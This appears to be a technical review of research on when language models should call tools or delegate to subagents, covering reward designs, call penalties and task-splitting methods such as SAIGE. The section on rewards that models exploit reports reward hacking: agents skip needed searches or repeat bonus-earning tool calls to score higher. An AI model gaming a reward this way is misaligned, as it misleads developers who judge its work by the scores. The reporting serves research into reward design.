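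Labels for a probe are easy to produce when a program can check the answers. Sun and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 with only 90 labelled tasks. Each model needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one network's activations does not work on another's. The same probe may still work on a new subject, since the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on the ordinary factual questions without further training.

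Companies that rent a closed model such as GPT-5.5 can't read or change its activations. But they can forbid, allow or require a tool call on each request, as *To Call or Not to Call* did through OpenAI's interface. A separate classifier could make that choice from the text of the question, trained on labels from the closed model's past mistakes. The poor results of the retrained Adaptive-RAG classifier suggest that such a classifier would need far more than 400 examples.

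## Training a model to choose

A prompt or controller has to work against the model's existing tendency to call tools or other agents. Training can change that tendency, either with examples of good decisions or with rewards for the decisions the model makes while solving problems. The most common reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and it often leads the model to delegate too much, which developers then try to correct.

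### When only the answer counts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer. It doesn't penalize calls to tools or other agents, so any gain in accuracy justifies a call.

In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project, Srinivasan tested this with a network of about 6,000 parameters, far too small to be a language model. The agent can think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. Without a tool, it correctly answers about 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. With the right tools, it almost always succeeds. A third of the tasks need both tools. Srinivasan trained the agent with different penalties per tool call.

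| Penalty per call | Calls per easy task | Calls per medium task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.5% |

With no penalty for tool calls, the agent used tools even on the easy tasks. With a penalty, its tool use came close to what the inequality predicts. At a penalty of 0.30, one call on a medium task gains 0.50 and loses 0.31 (0.30 for the call and 0.01 for the step), so it is worth making. On a medium task that needs both tools, the agent would lose 0.62 over two calls, so it should guess instead. The agent should therefore make one call on two-thirds of the medium tasks, an average of 0.67 calls per medium task. It averaged 0.71.

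Language models have no such fixed probabilities, but the number of calls they make can rise in the same way. Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, first on examples and then with a reward based only on the outcome. On a validation set of AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls rose from 2.2 per problem to 6.8. The 3-billion-parameter model's calls rose fastest. All three models ended above a ceiling that Zeng and colleagues had estimated from the most calls each model needed to reach a right answer before the reward stage.

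The rise alone doesn't prove waste, because accuracy rose too. The original 7B model solved 10.4% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the trained one solved 40.0%. A model that now solves harder problems may need more calls than the old ceiling allowed. The results after Zeng and colleagues added a penalty, described below, are better evidence.

Training can barely increase the number of tool calls, or even reduce it. On Countdown, a number puzzle, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that calls rose only from just below one per attempt to about one, while accuracy improved. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that works with images went from about 0.63 calls per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, which the paper attributes to an implicit penalty on needless calls. A reward based only on outcomes favours calls only where they raise accuracy, and neither encourages nor discourages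 them where they make no difference.

### Learning from worked examples

Qian and colleagues tried to correct over-delegation with examples instead of rewards. Each of their roughly 5,000 training questions combines something a model handles well with something it handles badly. One illustration pairs a fact about Apple that changes slowly with the company's newest chip, which a model has to look up. GPT-4o split every question into steps, marked whether each step needed a tool, and justified each choice. The tools were code, web search and asking the user. People checked 5% of the output at each stage and accepted more than 95% of what they checked.

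Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models on these annotated solutions. The table compares four of them with the same models before fine-tuning, which also had access to tools.

| Model | Maths: calls | Maths: accuracy | Current facts: calls | Current facts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 1.67 → 1.00 | 49% → 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 2.05 → 1.05 | 56% → 67% |
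| Mistral Small 24B | 1.55 → 0.79 | 76.0% → 69.8% | 1.73 → 1.00 | 62% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 67.5% → 72.5% | 2.08 → 1.01 | 63% → 66% |

Mistral Small lost six points on maths, so it had probably dropped some calls it needed. On a third kind of task, requests with missing details, four of the five models made more calls after training. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo went from 1.80 to 3.34 calls per request, and it recovered far more of the missing details because it had learned to ask the user. The examples therefore also corrected under-delegation.

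Their weakness is that GPT-4o decided which steps need a tool, so all five models learned the same boundary between reasoning and tool use. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8% on GSM8K, but only from 35.6% to 35.2% on the harder MATH problems.

Zeng and colleagues used the model's own attempts instead. They ran GSM8K training problems 1,024 times each and paired attempts at the same problem, preferring a right answer reached with zero or one call to an attempt with many. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred attempt y⁺ and a rejected attempt y⁻ at problem x, the loss is

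−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β, here 0.05, sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. The loss falls as the preferred attempt gains probability relative to the rejected one.

ReTool-32B, which other researchers had trained to use Python, went from 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem to 0.5, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Qwen3-8B went from 2.2 calls to 1.6, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%. On AIME 2024, however, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% as its calls dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. That is a loss of only three problems out of 30, and it gained two on AIME 2025. But a loss on hard problems would be unsurprising, because the preferred attempt in each pair is always the one with fewer calls. No pair compares an attempt that failed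 because it didn't make a call with one that succeeded because it did.

### A price on each call

If calls don't lower a model's reward, the direct remedy is to penalize them. In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 for each call, and −1 for a wrong answer regardless of the number of calls.

Let p be the model's chance of being right alone and q its chance after one call. The expected reward without the call is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With the call it is 0.95q − (1 − q), or 1.95q − 1. The call pays if

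q > (2 / 1.95) · p ≈ 1.026 · p,

so it has to raise the chance of success by about 2.6% of its old value. A model that is right half the time needs to reach 51.3%, and one that is right 90% of the time needs to reach 92.3%. Above 97.5%, no call can pay.

The penalty for calls applies only when the answer is correct, so calls reduce the expected reward less on hard problems. At p = 0.10, calls need to raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, the required gain would be 2.5 points at every level of difficulty, and a model that usually failed would have less reason to experiment with tools.

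Starting from models already trained with outcome-only reward, Zeng and colleagues continued training with the penalty. Each cell gives accuracy and calls per problem.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% / 2.2 | 40.0% / 4.5 | 23.3% / 8.6 |
| 7B, with penalty | 92.4% / 0.3 | 35.8% / 2.3 | 24.2% / 2.5 |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% / 0.5 | 56.9% / 3.2 | 54.7% / 4.1 |
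| 32B, with penalty | 94.9% / 0.1 | 59.2% / 1.5 | 53.3% / 1.7 |

Average calls fell by about two-thirds for the 7B model and somewhat less for the 32B one, while average accuracy changed by about a point or less. Most of the calls the 7B model made after outcome-only training were therefore unnecessary. The size of the reduction is less certain, because another test in the paper, which compares group sizes, reports 4.7 calls per problem instead of 1.7 for a 7B model with the same group size and a higher sampling temperature. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

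### What normalising does to a small penalty

Most of the methods in this section don't train on the raw reward. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an *advantage*,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The following three groups of 32 attempts show how this affects the 0.05 penalty.

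| Group | Right, no call | Right, one call | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right without a call, 8 right with one, 16 wrong | +1.03 | +0.97 | −1.00 |
| 16 right without a call, 15 right with one, 1 wrong | +0.25 | +0.10 | −5.55 |
| 16 right without a call, 16 right with one | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |

When half the attempts fail, training encourages a right answer with a needless call almost as strongly as one without. When nearly all succeed, it encourages the answer without a call more than twice as strongly. When all succeed, the rewards differ only by the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference to practically the same +1 and −1 even if the penalty is only 0.0005. Zeng and colleagues used a variant called DAPO that discards groups in which every attempt is right, so the last row does not apply to their training.

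Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, derive the general result. If the reward is R_acc + α · R_tool, where R_acc measures accuracy, R_tool rewards making few calls and α is small, the advantage is

A = (R_acc − mean of R_acc) / σ_acc + terms that shrink in proportion to α,

where σ_acc is the standard deviation of the accuracy reward. They conclude that a mild penalty has no real effect on needless calls and that a strong one suppresses useful calls.

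The first half of that conclusion is too strong, since a mild penalty worked for Zeng and colleagues. If a call makes no difference to the answer, attempts with and without it succeed equally often, and the accuracy terms cancel out over many problems. The penalty always pushes slightly against the call, so its effect adds up. The derivation does show that the strength of this push depends on how many attempts happened to succeed, which makes α hard to set.

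Yan and colleagues avoid this by normalising accuracy and efficiency separately. An attempt with T calls earns an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1) if its answer is right, and they compare that reward only with those of the other right attempts. The training loss is then

L = 1.0 · L(A_acc) + 0.15 · L(A_tool).

In the first group of the table, correct attempts with no call get an efficiency advantage of +1, and those with one call get −1. After weighting, the gap between them is 0.30 instead of 0.05, and it would stay the same if more of the other attempts succeeded or failed in the same proportions. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the efficiency term is zero, so a model that can't yet solve the problems learns to solve them before it learns to make fewer calls.

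This method, called HDPO, was used to train Metis, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with tools for code, text search and image search. The table gives accuracy for different weights on efficiency.

| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | Reasoning about charts | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4% | 74.6% | 46.3% | 76.3% |
| Weight 0 (outcome only) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| Weight 0.10 | 88.0% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
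| Weight 0.15 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| Weight 0.20 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

In the comparison Yan and colleagues highlight, the model used tools 98% of the time with outcome-only training and 2% of the time with their method. It also did better with their method, which suggests that it didn't need the tool for those questions. This fits what Ma and colleagues found, that training with image tools mostly improves what a model can do without them. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, since they come from the best of three weights (0.15) tested on the same benchmarks. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at 0.20 to the loss of useful calls, which is plausible, but they don't report call rates for each weight.

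### Comparing each attempt with the most economical one

A fixed charge treats the fifth call of a hard search like a needless sum on a calculator. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, ask instead how many calls the problem requires of this model. Their method, OTC-PO, estimates that number, n, as the fewest calls in any right attempt so far. It then multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that depends on n and on m, the number of calls in the attempt:

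- if n = 0, the factor is cos( mπ / (2m + c) ), where c is the maximum number of calls;
- if n > 0, the factor is sin( mπ / (m + n) ).

An attempt that makes exactly n calls gets a factor of 1. If the limit is four searches and the model has answered the question at least once without searching, one search reduces the factor to 0.87, two to 0.71 and four to 0.50. If the question needs one search, making two reduces the factor to 0.87.

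This is much harsher than subtracting 0.05. Once n is zero, a search increases the expected reward only if 0.87 · q is greater than p, so it has to raise the chance of success by a relative 15% or so. A model that is right 80% of the time alone and 90% with a search therefore learns to skip the search. The formula leaves out the price of searches and the harm of errors, which determine whether skipping is the better choice. A lucky guess can also set n to zero for a question the model usually gets wrong.

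Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with two outcome-only methods, Search-R1 for search and ToRL for Python. Each cell gives exact-match accuracy and calls per question.

| Model | Test | Outcome only | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 40.4% / 1.43 | 44.4% / 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 39.9% / 1.70 | 44.4% / 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 34.1% / 2.11 | 36.6% / 1.01 |
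| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.3% / 2.2 | 20.0% / 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 36.7% / 2.1 | 36.7% / 0.7 |

The search experiments also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so the reward may not explain the whole result. A second version works with PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts in groups, and applies the cosine factor to every question. It cut the 7B model's searches on Natural Questions from 3.28 to 1.04 with almost no change in accuracy, but the 3B model lost nearly five points of accuracy.

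Later papers disagree about OTC-PO. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that it reduces accuracy by 14.2%, but that matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in the original paper, a difference of one AIME problem. The two methods also had different call limits, one for AdaTIR and three for OTC-PO. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), adding the OTC efficiency term to a model that checks scientific claims reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks. It also halved the length of the model's responses.

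Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that a model trained with tools rarely produces an attempt without them, so n may stay too high simply because nobody tried. Their method, EAPO, disables tools in at least two of every 16 attempts. It also relaxes the penalty on hard problems. If d is the share of attempts that failed, and ε is a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as an attempt uses more calls than the most economical right one, the reward becomes

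[ d + (1 − d) · ε ] × the original reward.

An attempt with ε = 0.5 keeps 94% of its reward if only two of the 16 attempts were right (d = 0.875), and 53% if 15 were right. The penalty therefore falls mostly on problems the model has nearly mastered.

Qwen2.5-7B trained with EAPO made 2.08 calls per question on four sets of questions that need several facts, against 2.87 with ordinary GRPO. Its average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. The maths results are less impressive. The original model solved 90.2% of GSM8K problems without tools. After EAPO it solved 92.0% and still made 1.01 calls per problem, so it hadn't learned to skip Python on easy problems. EAPO also changes how much weight training gives to individual tokens, which could explain part of the accuracy gain.

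### Rewarding confident searches

A reward can also target the quality of the decision to search without penalizing every search. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its search queries. The model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer if that probability is above 0.4 or if it didn't search, and 0 otherwise.

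A 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model trained further with this confidence-based reward averaged 34.4% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 30.9% for one trained further with the ordinary reward. Individual steps were also checked for both kinds of error. The share of searches for something the model could have answered itself was 19.9% with the confidence-based reward and 21.1% without it. The difference was larger for steps without a search, of which 34.7% contained an error, compared with 42.0% for the other model.

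The method reduced under-delegation but did little about over-delegation, which makes sense because it measures confidence in the query, and that isn't evidence that the search is necessary. A model can be completely sure how to word a search for the capital of France even when it already knows the answer. Taking the lowest word probability in a query also favours short, conventional queries, because a longer query has more chances to contain an unlikely word.

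When Wu and colleagues used the reward from the start of training, the model never learned to search effectively. A likely reason is that the model's queries contain many low-probability tokens early in training. Its searches then receive no reward even when they lead to the right answer, while a correct guess without a search receives the full reward.

### Penalties that end all calls

A penalty for tool calls can teach a model to stop using tools altogether. In Srinivasan's experiment, this was the correct response to a penalty that was too high. The agent didn't call the tool even on hard tasks, where a call would have gained it 0.90, because the penalty was 1.00.

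Tool use can also collapse when calls are still worth making. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented OTC-PO in November 2026 on newer Qwen3.5 models with web search, page retrieval, Python and file reading. The 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300 of training. Group comparison makes such a collapse hard to reverse. Once the model stops using tools in every attempt at a problem, the group contains no evidence that a tool would have helped, so the reward doesn't lead the model back to using them.

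The two smaller models didn't collapse, but the 4B model still stopped making some of the calls it needed. After training, its calls per question on HotpotQA fell from 2.89 to 0.77, and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

CARE-PO, the alternative that Ye and colleagues propose, fixes a budget for each problem before training. A language model reads a successful recorded solution and reduces it to the essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget B. It also lists the evidence those steps should uncover. For an attempt with S calls that finds a fraction E of the evidence, the cost is

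u = (S + repeated calls) / B + (1 − E),

and a right answer earns 1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u)), where γ sets how sharply the reward changes with the cost.

Suppose B is 4 and γ is 1. If the model finds all the evidence, a correct answer earns 1.23 with two calls, 1.00 with four and 0.62 with eight. With no calls, the model finds no evidence, so the cost is 1 and a correct answer earns 1.00. This removes much of the incentive to guess. But a correct answer from memory also earns less than one confirmed with two searches, so this reward trains a model to research with few calls, not to rely on what it knows.

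The method also adds the recorded solution to each group, so there is always one example of successful tool use. During training, a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt changes γ, which makes the penalty for a call near the budget 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort. The same trained model can then run at either setting.

Ye and colleagues tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that often require many steps and several tools. Each cell gives the success rate and the number of calls per question. For OTC-PO at 27B, they used a version saved before the collapse.

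| Qwen3.5 model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% / 8.27 | 28.1% / 4.14 | 31.9% / 5.01 | 31.9% / 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2% / 8.26 | 40.6% / 5.01 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 43.8% / 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3% / 10.66 | 52.1% / 5.57 | 57.4% / 5.20 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

The tags alone achieve little. Before training, the 9B model with the low-effort tag made 7.01 calls and succeeded on 37.0% of questions.

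Over half of the calls that the 9B model avoided at low effort came from attempts that would otherwise have run to the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those attempts failed anyway. Much of what the model learned was therefore when to give up a hopeless search, which is useful but different from knowing when to start a search. A language model that reviewed the removed calls classed 21% of them as necessary. Losing necessary calls hurt the 9B model on easier questions. Its success rate on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions need only two facts, fell from 75.8% before training to 63.2% at low effort. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses on this test or three similar ones.

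### Rewards that models exploit

Training pushes a model toward whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if the designer didn't intend it. Wang and colleagues first tried adding the efficiency factor to the reward for a right answer, and found that the model could score higher by making fewer calls without answering correctly. For example, if a search raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20 but lowers the efficiency factor from 1 to 0.87, the model earns 1.10 on average by skipping the search and 1.07 by searching. Multiplying the two terms instead gives a wrong answer no reward, however few calls the model makes, so skipping the search earns 0.10 on average and searching earns 0.17.

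The opposite happened in Srinivasan's project when the reward included a bonus for good calls. The agent received 0.10 for every call to a tool that suited the task and lost 0.05 for every call to one that didn't. It could collect the bonus repeatedly, so it made 8.1 calls per task, close to the limit of ten steps. Those calls earned about 0.80, nearly as much as the right answer. Accuracy was still 98%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Giving the bonus only once for each tool would have removed the reason to repeat calls.

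### When the boundary moves

Training sets a boundary between answering alone and using a tool, and that boundary is right for one model, one set of tools and one price. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of being right when it uses a search engine, and a search has a scaled cost of 0.05. The model should search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below 0.90. If the search engine gets worse and the 0.95 drops to 0.80, the right boundary falls to 0.75. A model that still uses the old boundary will search when its chance of being right alone is 0.85, and will get a value of 0.75 after the cost instead of 0.85.

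Training data from weaker models can teach a stronger model to call tools it doesn't need. Yan and colleagues found that many public examples of tool use came from weaker models, which had called tools for fairly simple questions. Before training Metis, they removed every example that Qwen3-VL-8B solved without tools in all eight attempts. The filtering would have to be repeated for the next base model, which may be able to solve different examples without tools.

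An effort tag like the one in CARE-PO lets an operator respond to a change in price without retraining, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of what the model knows or how good the tool is. To correct such an estimate, the developer has to collect new attempts with the current model and tools. The same is true for models trained to hand work to other agents. A probe takes less work to update. Sun and colleagues fitted usable ones with 90 labelled tasks, while Srinivasan's agent took 50,000 steps to learn when to use two simple tools, and Zeng and colleagues needed up to a day on 64 processors for each round of reinforcement learning on a 7B model.

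## When handing work to subagents pays

Most of the evidence so far concerns tools such as calculators and search engines. Another agent differs from these tools because it does its own reasoning. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, describes the usual arrangement, which products such as Claude Code and Codex support. A main agent, or orchestrator, starts a subagent through a tool call. The subagent works in its own context window, with its own prompt and a restricted set of tools, and returns its results when it finishes.

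A calculator needs only an expression, but a subagent needs a briefing in words, because its context doesn't include the conversation that led to the request. If the user said earlier that a report must leave out one client, the subagent will probably include that client unless the orchestrator passes the instruction on. The subagent's reply is also harder to check than a calculator's, because it summarises work the orchestrator hasn't seen and may leave out a doubt or a detail that matters later.

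The most obvious gain is speed, because subagents can work in parallel. Three subagents that each spend ten minutes researching a company finish in about ten minutes, while one agent would need thirty. A subagent can also read 100,000 tokens of documents and return 500, so the orchestrator keeps only those 500 in its context for the remaining steps. And a subagent can have instructions, tools or even a model better suited to its job than the orchestrator's.

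However, the orchestrator has to write the briefing, information gets lost on the way to and from the subagents, and agents repeat each other's work, for example by opening the same files. The cost-benefit inequality still applies, but both the chance of success and the cost now depend on how the orchestrator divides the task.

### Where a task comes apart

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, argue that the decision should follow from how the steps of a task depend on each other. They draw the record of a task as a graph in which each step xₜ is a point, made up of what the agent observed and what it did. An arrow runs from an earlier step xᵢ to a later step xₜ if the agent would do noticeably worse at xₜ without xᵢ in its history. In symbols, the arrow exists when

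Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ without xᵢ) < Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ) − δ,

where Q is the expected return of action aₜ given the observation oₜ and the history Hₜ, and δ is a threshold that screens out trivial losses. Nobody can compute Q exactly for a real task. When Yuan and colleagues drew such graphs, they judged whether later steps would fail or need another attempt if the earlier step's output were missing.

An arrow is a *bridge edge* if removing it splits the graph into two unconnected parts. Suppose an agent must find which company makes a drug and then analyse that company's finances. The search may take many steps, but the analysis needs only the company's name, so the arrow that carries the name is a bridge. Changing a program is often different, because a late edit can depend on a dozen files that the agent read at different times. If two arrows connect the halves of a task, neither is a bridge, because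 the halves stay connected when either one is removed.

Removing every bridge divides the task into subtasks, each of which can go to its own agent. The bridges then show what the agents have to tell each other.

### What a split saves

The benefit that Yuan and colleagues calculate is a smaller context. Let c(x) be the cost of keeping step x in the context during one later step. For a single agent that takes T steps and keeps everything, the total is

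C(τ) = Σₜ Σ_{i<t} c(xᵢ), with t running from 1 to T.

A subagent pays the same kind of cost for its own steps. It also pays for each item that arrives over a bridge, from the step that first needs the item until the subtask ends:

C(τₖ) = Σₜ Σ_{i<t} c(xᵢ) + Σ_bridges c(x_p) × (number of steps from x_q to the end of the subtask),

where the first sum covers only the subtask's own steps, and each bridge runs from x_p in another subtask to x_q in this one.

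Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking one unit of work. If one agent does them all in a single context, that context contains one earlier step at the second step, two at the third, and nine at the tenth. The task could instead be split into two halves of five steps, where the second half needs one item from the first half as soon as it starts.

| | Own earlier steps | Item from the other half | Total |
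|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ten steps | 45 | – | 45 |
| First agent, five steps | 10 | – | 10 |
| Second agent, five steps | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The split lowers the total from 45 units to 25. In the single context, each of the last five steps carries all of the first five, which adds 25 units. After the split, each carries only one item in their place, which adds 5. The reduction grows with the length of the task. With 100 steps, the split lowers the total from 4,950 units to 2,500.

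Yuan and colleagues prove the general result as a lemma: splitting a task at a single bridge never increases the total context that the steps carry. The later steps already had to carry the item that crosses the bridge, so a split can only remove items. If the first part is a single step, for example, its output crosses the bridge, so the split removes nothing and the total stays at 45. Applying the lemma repeatedly extends it to any number of bridges.

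The cost formula supports splitting in more cases than the bridge rule allows. If the second half of the ten-step task needed two items from the first, there would be no bridge between the halves, yet the total for the split would be only 30 units. The split would save nothing only if the second half needed all five items. By this measure, the value of splitting depends on how much information the second half needs from the first, and a single link is the easiest case.

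### What the formula leaves out

A single agent can shrink its context without help. If it replaces its first five steps with a summary that counts as 1 unit, its total is also 25, excluding the work of writing the summary. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores such compression. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of compression, based on building a personal assistant. If a summary drops a constraint that the user set early on, the agent gets no sign that anything is missing, and it can't recover the constraint once the original text is gone. A handover between agents has the same weakness unless the harness keeps the first agent's record.

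The formula also leaves out the briefing. In the ten-step example, a 4-unit briefing that stays in the second agent's context for all five of its steps adds 20 units, which cancels the saving. Standard instructions and tool descriptions matter less than one might expect, because the model processes them at every step whether one agent or two do the work. But a new agent may need extra steps to orient itself, and it starts without the recently processed text that many providers discount.

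The lemma's largest limitation is that it assumes the whole graph is known in advance, while an agent learns which steps depend on which only as it works. The orchestrator therefore has to predict the bridges, and the lemma doesn't cover what happens if it splits the work in the wrong place. The lemma also concerns only cost, so experiments are needed to find out whether a shorter context improves the answers.

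### Splitting only at predicted bridges

Yuan and colleagues built a method called SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution) around this prediction problem. Instead of planning the whole division at the start, the agent considers a split as it works:

1. After a step, it estimates which later steps will need the result.
2. If only one will, it checks whether that link is a bridge in the graph so far.
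3. If so, it starts a subagent for the work beyond the bridge and waits. Otherwise it carries on alone.
4. If the subagent fails, the agent records what went wrong and tries again, up to a limit.

Each agent stores its results when it finishes, and other agents look them up at the step that needs them. If a subagent needs an item only at the last of five steps, the item therefore takes up space in its context for one step instead of five. The parent waits while a subagent works, so the algorithm as published keeps the context cleaner but does not run work in parallel.

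The experiments compared SAIGE with a single agent and three earlier multi-agent methods, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents. All of them ran in OpenAI's Codex harness with at most four agents, and subagents could not create their own subagents. Terminal Bench 2.1 tests command-line tasks, NL2Repo tests writing a complete code repository from one written specification, Deep Research Bench II tests writing research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay tests everyday assistant work. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with each score followed by the number of input and output tokens in millions.

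| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 (475 / 8) | 48.7 (1,408 / 10) | 51.5 (2,805 / 7) | 53.6 (189 / 2) |
| TDAG | 71.5 (542 / 13) | 47.4 (1,562 / 15) | 54.4 (3,895 / 23) | 59.9 (218 / 3) |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 (533 / 12) | 44.2 (1,386 / 15) | 53.4 (3,240 / 21) | 65.9 (233 / 4) |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 (621 / 16) | 41.0 (1,380 / 14) | 48.4 (3,816 / 23) | 52.7 (222 / 3) |
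| SAIGE | 75.5 (501 / 10) | 49.2 (1,282 / 11) | 55.2 (2,745 / 20) | 71.8 (185 / 3) |

On the two programming benchmarks, the three earlier methods (TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents) all scored lower than a single agent. On research and everyday tasks, TDAG and DynTaskMAS scored higher than the single agent, but Graph-of-Agents did not. Graph-of-Agents was designed to combine different models, and here every agent used the same one. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on programming and scored highest on the other two benchmarks.

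The pattern was much the same with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its single agent scored 77.1 on Terminal Bench and 54.1 on NL2Repo, compared with 75.1 and 53.3 for SAIGE, and the other methods scored lower still. SAIGE led on research, 55.7 to 52.8, and on everyday tasks, 74.4 to 62.3.

The token savings are less clear than the scores. On research with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE used 60 million fewer input tokens than the single agent but 13 million more output tokens, so it costs more overall if output tokens are priced at more than about 4.6 times the input rate.

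Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to bridges, which they found to be rarer in programming than in research and everyday work. They reached this explanation by examining the records afterwards, and the two example graphs they publish cover one Terminal Bench task and one AgentIF-OneDay task. A stronger test would count the bridges in each task beforehand, then check whether tasks with more bridges gain more from splitting. It would also separate the effect of bridges from other differences between writing code and writing reports.

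### More agents and false splits

Allowing SAIGE more agents helped only up to a point. The next table shows its score and input tokens, in millions, at different agent limits with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Maximum agents | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 (2,805) | 53.6 (189) |
| 2 | 51.2 (2,578) | 62.5 (165) |
| 3 | 55.0 (2,694) | 69.3 (172) |
| 4 | 55.2 (2,745) | 71.8 (185) |
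| 5 | 52.9 (3,913) | 67.3 (239) |
| 6 | 53.7 (6,312) | 64.0 (352) |

With a limit of four agents, letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the everyday score from 71.8 to 66.4 and the research score from 55.2 to 54.9. Adding a further level lowered them to 63.2 and 52.2, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues note that AgentIF-OneDay tasks have 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide a task into about four parts, the same number as the best limit on agents. Because the limit is only a maximum, a method that split only at real bridges would leave the spare agents unused with a higher limit, and its score wouldn't fall. SAIGE's score did fall, so it was probably splitting tasks where it shouldn't have. A strict limit on the number of agents prevents some of those mistakes.

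Yuan and colleagues measured the mistakes by marking the true bridges in AgentIF-OneDay tasks and comparing them with each method's splits. *Precision* is the share of splits that fall on true bridges, and *recall* is the share of true bridges where the method split. On a task with three true bridges, an agent that makes two splits, both correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. An agent that makes six splits and finds all three bridges has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1.

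Precision correlated more strongly with success than recall did. This makes sense because a missed split leaves one agent with everything it needs, only in a longer context, while a false split can leave a subagent without information it needs. But the measure of success exaggerates the difference, because it divides each score by the tokens used and so penalises additional agents even when they don't make the answer worse.

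One Terminal Bench task shows how a false split can stop all progress. The task was to build a version of *Doom* that would run on a simulated processor. The compiler settings depended on how the simulator laid out its memory, but the predicted graph lacked that link. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the program. Yuan and colleagues call the missing link an omitted bridge edge. It caused a false split, not a missed one, because it separated the build from information it depended on.

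Predicting the links between tasks during the work, rather than fixing them in advance, also seems to help. In Zhu and colleagues' assistant, a model draws the whole task graph before a scheduler runs it. When Yuan and colleagues similarly fixed SAIGE's graph in advance, its everyday score fell from 71.8 to 68.9, while its research score barely changed.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

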